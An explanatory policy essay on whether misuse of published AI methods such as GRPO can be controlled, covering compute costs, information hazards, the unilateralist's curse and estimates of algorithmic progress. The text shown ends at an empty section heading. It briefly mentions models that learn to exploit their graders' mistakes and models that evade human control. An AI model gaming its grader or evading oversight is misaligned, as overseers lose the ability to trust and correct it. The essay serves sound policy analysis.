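# Can the misuse of published AI algorithms be controlled? The case for and against releasing research that makes AI more capable

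## What is released when an AI algorithm is published?

An AI algorithm is a method for training or running an AI system. Researchers have traditionally published such methods, usually in a paper with equations and test results, and sometimes with computer code. Publication lets other researchers check the work and build on it. It also makes the method available to people who may want to do harm with it, and nobody can undo the release. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described a field divided over how to respond. Researchers disagree partly about the size of the risk and partly about whether withholding a result achieves much, since another group with enough motivation may develop and release the same thing.

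People use "open-sourcing AI" for several different acts, which makes the argument harder to follow. A developer can release an idea, working code, training data, a model's weights, or access to a model through a paid or free service. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without training it.

| Release | What the recipient can do at once | What the recipient must still supply |
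|---|---|---|
| The idea, in a paper | Understand the method and write a version of it | Code, data, chips, engineers, and often a model to start from |
| Working code | Apply the method without rebuilding it | Data, chips, people who can operate the code, and often a model to start from |
| Training data | Study it, or train on it | A method, code, chips and engineers |
| Trained weights | Run the model privately, or train it further | Chips to run it on, and serving software, which is free |
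| Access through a service | Send requests and read the answers | An account, usually money, and the company's continuing permission |

Most releases include only part of this list. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few laboratories always publish systems that run, and that papers often lack the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication. Similarly, *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, observes that developers of capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them. The institute released all of these for its own six language models, which gives a sense of how much other developers leave out. Besides the weights, which take up 758 gigabytes for the largest model, it released 380 saved stages of training,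 21.6 terabytes of data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

Releasing a model's weights and offering it as a service both let others use a finished model, but only the service leaves the developer in control. A company that runs a model as a service can refuse requests, close accounts and change the model. It can do none of this once it releases the weights, which is why Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call that step irreversible. Scientists value this permanence because they can rerun fixed weights indefinitely, while a hosted model may change over time. This was part of the reason *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, used an open-weight model for one of its two arms. Publishing an algorithm is just as irreversible, but an algorithm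 is much less complete than a trained model, and how much that matters depends on the cost of training one.

### Training a model and running one

Training a language model starts with random weights. The training program gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pre-training, and developers follow it with shorter stages that improve particular skills. Running the model, also called inference, uses the weights to produce answers one token at a time without changing them.

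Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, and running takes about two. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Applied to the 49 billion weights used per token, the rule gives roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pre-training and 10<sup>11</sup> for each token of output. Pre-training therefore took about as much arithmetic as writing ten billion answers of 10,000 tokens each.

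That ratio explains the gap in chips. Someone who wants to run one copy mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an instruction page from a free software project for serving models, shows how to fit the model's roughly 890 gigabytes onto one server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). If each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, those eight would need about a century to do the pre-training, even with the extra memory that training requires, while ten thousand would need about a month.

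Published estimates suggest that the largest models also take far more GPUs to train than to run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates tens of thousands for training and a few dozen for each running copy. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some fifty times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

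A single server can run far fewer copies of a model than a company can. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a huge number of copies at once, "millions" by the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person who downloads the weights can run only as many copies as their own hardware will hold. Still, one server can handle a fair amount of work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, running on four AMD accelerators in one server, produced about 1,300 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests.

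### A published algorithm: group relative policy optimization

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving scores, instead of by imitating examples. The usual algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model alongside the main one to estimate how good a score to expect. That second model is typically about as large as the first, and takes up memory and computation accordingly. GRPO does without it, and takes the expected score from the model's other answers to the same question. It works in a loop:

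1. The training program puts a question to the model and samples a group of answers. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question.
2. It scores each answer. Shao and colleagues used a separate model trained to judge answers; a fixed rule, such as checking the final number, also works.
3. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's "advantage".
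4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and moves on to new questions.

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, there is no difference in scores to learn from.

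Written out, the algorithm adjusts the weights θ to maximise the following quantity, given here in the slightly shorter form that DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]
$$

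$$
\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

Here *q* is a question, *o<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *G* sampled answers, *r<sub>i</sub>* is its score and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage. The ratio *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's current probability of giving that answer divided by the probability when the answer was sampled. The "clip" term removes the benefit of pushing that ratio outside a band around 1, so that no single batch of answers changes the model too much. The last term measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

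A competent programmer can implement this algorithm from its published description and also change it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, drops the penalty term and adapts the method to models that use outside tools.

### What the paper leaves the reader to find

GRPO improves a model that already exists. Shao and colleagues applied it to a mathematics model with seven billion weights, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later applied it to a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The tests differ, so the gains cannot be compared directly, but the strength of the starting model evidently mattered a great deal.

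The base model was also the expensive part. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated cost of 5.6 million dollars. The GRPO run for R1-Zero used 512 of the same chips for about 198 hours, which is under 4% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. Someone with only the 2024 paper would have had the method for this smaller run but not the base model it started from.

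The recipient also needs problems whose answers can be graded. Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 mathematics questions. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek graded mathematics by the final answer and code by running it against tests. It avoided using trained models to grade reasoning tasks because it had found that a model in a long training run learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. The need for grading limits what someone can do with the algorithm if they want to misuse it. GRPO applies almost directly to tasks where a program can check success, but when the only real test is a laboratory experiment, grading is slow and expensive or relies on a trained model whose mistakes the new model may learn to exploit.

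Using a published algorithm also takes chips and skill. Shao and colleagues set the penalty *β* at 0.04, while DeepSeek set it at 0.001 for R1-Zero, and a newcomer could not tell from the formula which value to use. DeepSeek also warns that a clipping band that is too narrow wastes much of the learning signal, and that one that is too wide can make training unstable. Pre-training a large model from scratch takes even more chips and skill. The K2-Horizon team expected regular hardware faults, saved its work about every 250 steps, and had a monitor check the training error every half hour and rewind the run when something went wrong. Pilz and colleagues note that a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model without researchers who know how to use it.

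However, a recipient does not have to fill these gaps alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) ran GRPO on four GPUs, using a small model that DeepSeek had released and code adapted from an open reproduction of R1, so others had already done most of the engineering. The K2-Horizon release provides even more, so its recipients lack little except chips and experienced staff. How much a published algorithm adds to anyone's power therefore depends heavily on what else is public at the time.

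### Capability-improving research and its misuse

Capability-improving research lets a developer build a more able model, or an equally able one more cheaply. GRPO did both by raising test scores and removing the need for a second large model. Like most such research, it does not concern weapons or crime. The algorithm is general, and any harm comes from what someone builds with it.

Misusing an algorithm means using it to build or adapt a model in order to cause serious harm. Pilz and colleagues' catastrophic cases include models that find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which an attacker could use against hospitals or power grids, models that help design biological weapons, and models that evade human control. The last case is usually an accident rather than misuse, though the two become hard to tell apart when a developer knows of the danger and goes ahead. Barnett defines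 the danger more broadly, counting a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, or if someone could modify it to do harm.

One of these abilities, attacking computers, can already be measured in models that anyone can download. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model yet released when its weights became public on 26 July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls and cyber security, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building working attacks on recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models remained well ahead.

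To turn a formula like GRPO's into an attack of this kind, someone has to obtain or train a strong model, find the chips, assemble the graded problems, and then use the result against a target that may have defences. A government or company might be able to intervene at each of these steps, although training gets cheaper every year and useful methods spread to other developers. The central question about control is whether such intervention can contain misuse once the algorithm is public. The answer also bears on whether researchers should publish work that makes AI more capable.

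## Does the fact that an algorithm cannot be recalled mean its misuse cannot be controlled?

Arguments about publishing AI research often treat three claims as one: that nobody can recall a published method, that nobody can withhold a method for long because other researchers will find it too, and that nobody can control the misuse of a method once it is public. The history of the hydrogen bomb shows that people can control the misuse of a method even when nobody can recall it.

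Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Nobody could take the article back. Yet four decades later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons of any kind and knew of no non-state group that had ever had one. He gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit. Those efforts could target materials, because even the simplest atomic weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

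### The case that misuse is beyond control

A careful version of the argument for AI algorithms has three premises:

1. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the copies are permanent.
2. Nobody oversees what people do with their copies.
3. Misusing the algorithm takes nothing scarce beyond the algorithm itself.

If all three hold, a government or company has nothing to restrict, and anyone who wants to misuse the algorithm can.

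A published algorithm cannot be recalled. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," and a method like GRPO is easier to copy than most inventions because it can be written out in full on a page of mathematics. A court could order a website to take the paper down, but readers would still have the copies on their own machines.

The premise about oversight is mostly true as well, since nobody is watching when a stranger runs published code at home. Some developers release their code under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, but this does little against malicious users. To enforce a licence, the owner has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them, usually after the harm is done. Someone planning an attack on a hospital already risks prison and will not be deterred by the terms of a licence. They may not even need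 the licensed code, since they can write their own version from the paper. A patent would cover the method, but patents require publication, and the owner has to enforce them through the same slow lawsuits. Licence terms mainly influence companies with assets and a reputation to lose. They have least influence on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

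The remaining premise is about scarcity, and a thought experiment of Bostrom's shows how much depends on it. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might have persuaded the American government to close every physics department, but students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the same method. The government would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries, search houses and keep people under constant surveillance, and some people would still have destroyed cities for money or out of curiosity. The knowledge in this story is just as permanent as real nuclear physics, and its private use is just as hard to watch, so control fails only because the weapon no longer needs a scarce material.

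Whether an attacker needs anything scarce to misuse a published AI algorithm depends on what they want to do. An attacker who can adapt a downloadable model doesn't have to pay for pre-training, so the GRPO paper can be almost all they lack. The same paper can be nearly useless to an attacker who needs an ability beyond any public model, because they would have to pay for pre-training themselves.

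*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this property of a publication its "sufficiency". Publications range from those that contain everything needed to do the harm to those that help only someone who also invests heavily in resources and further knowledge. One of its examples, a 2003 paper on mechanical locks, seems to be near the dangerous end because it showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Most AI algorithms are far less sufficient. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

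Even if an algorithm needs nothing scarce, its misuse can be partly controlled, because the targets can have defences. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user, though some viruses have no vaccine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* relies on defence. It estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and considers export controls on chips a weak way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It concludes that governments can limit the harm as these abilities spread, and should urgently invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

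People also disagree about whether mass harm is getting easier. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs or computer hacking. It also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. The request for data is fair, and the test scores of downloadable models only partly meet it. Kimi K3's improvement at building browser attacks is evidence of growing ability, but a count of successful attacks would be better evidence of growing harm.

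### Why withholding a method is difficult

If publication creates a danger, researchers might prefer not to publish. Bostrom's earlier paper *Information Hazards* (2011) gives this problem its vocabulary. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information which may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates several forms, and three of them matter most for algorithms:

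- In a **data hazard**, the danger is in the details, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- In an **idea hazard**, a general idea is enough, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details.
- In an **attention hazard**, the information is already public, and the harm comes from pointing out how useful it is.

Model weights are clearly data, since nobody can guess them. GRPO is closer to an idea, because a researcher who hears that a model's other answers can replace the second model can work out much of the rest. A laboratory that keeps its code private but describes the idea will therefore slow down beginners far more than experts. Even the news that something works can help competitors, because they then know that the search is worth their money. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer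 that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Szilard faced a related difficulty when he asked colleagues not to publish on chain reactions, since he would persuade few of them without explaining why, and explaining would spread the idea.

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because knowledge brings such large benefits that society may still produce too little of it. He also warns that secrecy has often served the people who hold the secrets. Besides publishing or hiding a dangerous discovery, scientists can also put less effort into making it. His example is a country that has far better weapons than its rivals and can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. The same reasoning applies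 to an AI company whose methods leak at a similar rate, although a company with close competitors is less free to slow down than that country.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon release the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count as a reason to publish. If every group reasons that way, every group publishes, even when all of them would have preferred that nobody did. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This seems right while only a few groups who might cooperate have the result, but much less persuasive once one of them has released it. Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account the separate possibility that attackers will make the discovery themselves. Even a temporary delay has some value because, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note, it can give defenders time to prepare.

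### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups hold the same result, all want what is best for the world, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the groups will then release harmful results too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It resembles a problem in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

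In their model, the release has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the release would do more harm than good. Each of *N* groups estimates this value with a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that an error is below a given size. A group releases the result if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful result, the chance *p* that one group makes this mistake, and the chance *P* that at least one of them does, are

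$$
p = 1 - F(-V^*), \qquad P = 1-(1-p)^N .
$$

If ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a result, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The chance of at least one wrong release is about 40%. With 20 groups it is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the ten groups would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5%.

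These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the true chance lower than 40%. But the model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good. Laboratories also gain recruits and prestige by publishing, which makes them more likely to release their work.

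Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The groups could share evidence before deciding, though this is a problem when the evidence is itself the hazard. Each group could also ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, a group deciding alone should release anything it values above zero, but each of four groups should require an estimated value of at least 1, which is one standard deviation of the error. A third option is to vote. If the ten groups from the example follow the majority, a wrong release requires at least six of them to make the same mistake, which has about a three in a million chance of happening if their errors are independent. Shared errors would make it considerably more likely, and the vote works only if everyone who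 can release the result respects it.

Such a rule might suppress good ideas along with bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it might not have helped if everyone had followed it in the past, since much progress came from people whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform, that a general rule would slow progress in most fields, and that anyone who wants a particular result withheld should argue from the specific harm it could do. Bostrom and colleagues partly answer these objections by arguing that modern science rewards originality far more than earlier societies did, and that successful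 mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, though neither side has counted how many there were of each.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful way to judge when the curse matters, based on what happens after the first step. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should normally pass it on, even with signs of side effects, because many later stages of testing are designed to catch a dangerous drug. The chemists who put lead in petrol in the 1920s had no comparable testing to rely on, so they should have been much more careful. Armstrong concludes that the curse is most serious for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and expects future AI to combine all three. For algorithms, this means that the danger of a mistaken publication depends on later controls. One laboratory's mistake is survivable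 if somebody reliably checks the large training runs that would turn a method into a dangerous model, but without such checks the decision to publish may be the last safeguard.

### How openness changes over time

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where "openness" means promptly releasing code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He judged almost any increase in openness to be desirable in the short term, because more people could use a method at little extra cost and the economic benefits would probably outweigh the harm from particular misuses. He expected the immediate effect to be small, since so much AI research was already public.

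Bostrom's long-term assessment is more mixed, mainly because of competition between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, the gaps between developers are smaller, and the leader can do less for safety without being overtaken. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to design and test after the rest of a very advanced system is ready. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place to a competitor who skipped it. Any safety measure that makes a system slower or less able creates the same problem. He also sees some long-term benefits, since a small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI, and outsiders can notice dangers that a developer has persuaded itself to ignore.

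One compromise is to publish now and stop when systems become dangerous. Bostrom takes this option seriously because methods published early would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered. However, a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits, which is one of the main reasons to want openness. The compromise also requires someone to recognise when to stop. Barnett doubts that anyone can, since nobody knows what abilities a system will have before it is trained.

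Bostrom argues in the 2017 paper that once algorithms are common property, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Governments can control computing power to some extent, whereas any small team could have a breakthrough idea. Publishing algorithms therefore makes control over chips more important, but does not by itself make control impossible. He allows for an exception if the world already has more than enough hardware for very advanced AI and lacks only a final insight. In that case, open research makes it more likely that a small group will supply the insight and gain enormous power.

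### What can still be reversed

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how hard each would be to undo. Restraining development is a broader aim than stopping misuse, but it depends on the same inputs.

| Rating | Developments that Barnett places there |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer running of models to gain ability; development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of AI models that operate on their own |
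| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett gives no scoring method or data for these ratings, so they are his judgement, and his reasons have to be inferred from his discussion of each development. On monitoring, he writes that if somebody found a way to deceive the devices that check how chips are used, states could demand to see everything the chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. A shutdown would be expensive because it would also stop useful work, but it is possible as long as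 the chips are in known places. If governments lose track of the chips, neither remedy is available, which is why he rates that failure worse. The boundaries between ratings are rough, though. Barnett writes that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but in his table he rates the loss of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

A government can switch off chips, but it cannot take back a better algorithm from people who have learned it. Algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year, on the estimates Barnett cites, so a government that limits training runs by size would have to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller groups of chips. Barnett still proposes restricting large training runs, along with further research that makes AI more capable, so that training a dangerous model with the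 methods already public would require a large and visible supply of chips. He thinks this approach would probably fail if algorithms improved until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Anyone with the published methods would then need almost nothing scarce to misuse them, and control would depend on defences.

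## How fast do published methods cut the cost of building a dangerous model?

Barnett cites a range of 3× to 60× for the yearly fall in training compute, which is too wide to show how soon a small group could train a dangerous model. Cheaper training helps newcomers, but it also lets the largest developers do more with the money they already spend. Pilz and colleagues built a small formal model to separate the two effects.

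### From dollars to ability

In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The available chips turn this money into a compute budget of *b* operations, and the available algorithms turn the compute into a level of performance *p*:

$$
b=f_h(i),\qquad p=f_a(b)=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)
$$

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts text. A capability, such as writing working programs, appears when performance passes some threshold, and developers find it hard to predict where that threshold lies. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. If *f<sub>c</sub>* stands for the two combined, then

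$$
f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i).
$$

A developer who spends the same amount each year gets a better model each time. Matching last year's performance also costs less, so more people can afford to do it. Pilz and colleagues call the first the performance effect and the second the access effect. In their example, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, anyone who spent $1,000 could train a better one.

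Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods, and that the requirement falls tenfold every year. A company that can use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could train the model after one year, a smaller firm with 10<sup>24</sup> after three, and an individual with 10<sup>22</sup> after five. By then, the company could use its 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that would take 10<sup>31</sup> today. The company reaches each new capability first, and in this example it has four years before an individual can match it. Pilz and colleagues want developers and governments to use that time to test for dangers, share what they find and build defences. For example, a company could use its strongest model to find software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them.

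The largest developers' lead seems to come mainly from spending. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributed 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used to train them.

The basic version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets every improvement, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. In practice, the leaders' budgets grow quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Companies also keep some of their methods to themselves, which widens their lead further. Released or stolen weights narrow that lead. If the company in the example released its weights, the individual would no longer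 have to wait four years.

### When a lead gives little protection

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Better methods have since added almost nothing to the leaders' accuracy, but they have made that accuracy cheaper to reach, so everyone else catches up. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, defenders will eventually face attackers whose models are about as good as their own. A large developer could still run many more copies of its model.

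In some fields, even a clear lead may not help the defender. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They call such abilities offence-dominant and argue that governments should watch for them early and prepare ways to restrict their spread, since waiting for a better defensive model may not work.

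Some potentially dangerous models have never needed a large budget. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 around the same time. An eight-chip server of the kind that runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro could perform 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in about nine hours. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but note that biological design tools similar to AlphaFold could play an important part in weapons development. Because these tools need so little compute, cheaper training hardly changes who can build them.

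### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers know the hardware half of the model fairly well. The compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The algorithmic half is much harder to measure because nobody can observe an algorithm's quality directly. Researchers compare trained models and express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older one. If the old method takes 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to reach some test score and the new one takes 10<sup>22</sup>, the gain is 3.

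The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, whose result is summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a reduction of a little under 3× a year. This is best read as a historical rate, because the basic design of language models changed during that period and the figure leaves out the later stages of training, where much of the recent improvement has come from.

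Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer models by placing 179 of them on one scale of ability *C*, using their scores on 38 tests. They then related ability to training compute *F*:

$$
C = k\ln F + b
$$

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The estimates Δ*b* ≈ 0.297 and *k* ≈ 0.168 give about 6× a year. The value of *k* is the weak point, because only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate it. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

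A more direct method is to pick a level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16× a year. A weighted average of the lines, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives 60× a year because some lines are very steep. Scher expected a fall of about 20× in the following year.

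Estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall often rest on trend lines through only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. After reviewing the literature in February 2026, Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave a best guess of about 10× a year, including the later stages of training.

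Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about 3× a year. The match with the 2024 figure is partly a coincidence, because that figure is for training. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Running costs matter to someone who has downloaded a model, but someone who has to train one needs the training figures.

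Two estimates from autumn 2026 are lower. *Pretraining Progress is Mostly Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models from scratch using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, and measured a gain of 1.57× a year. Tadepalli pooled four earlier estimates, giving priority to running costs, and got about 2.5×.

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
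| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, retrained at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models on a common scale of ability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
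| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement after a review | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200×, around an expected 20× |

The ranges use different confidence levels, so their widths are only roughly comparable. The 2024 paper's range comes from Epoch AI's review and reflects updated data.

The estimates differ partly because the low ones mostly cover pre-training, while the high ones include at least some of the later stages, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from early reasoning models alone at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Another reason is that MIRI tracks the most efficient model at each moment, whereas the 2024 paper assumes that every developer has equally good methods on any given date, which is clearly false. Ho,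 the paper's first author, accepts a criticism that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

High estimates can also leave out some of the compute used. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a better algorithm. Some of the high estimates try to exclude distilled models, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which would make overall progress look faster than it is.

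Tracking a fixed level of ability is the right way to study who can build a dangerous model, even though the data are thin, because it measures the access effect directly. Mertens and colleagues have more models to work with. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in little more than two years, and almost 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. But they attribute only about half of the major developers' efficiency gains to progress shared across the field, and the rest to advances specific to particular companies. The shared part came to 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. That seems a better guide to what published methods contribute than 16× or 60×, although it also includes improvements in public data.

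### From a frontier budget to a small one

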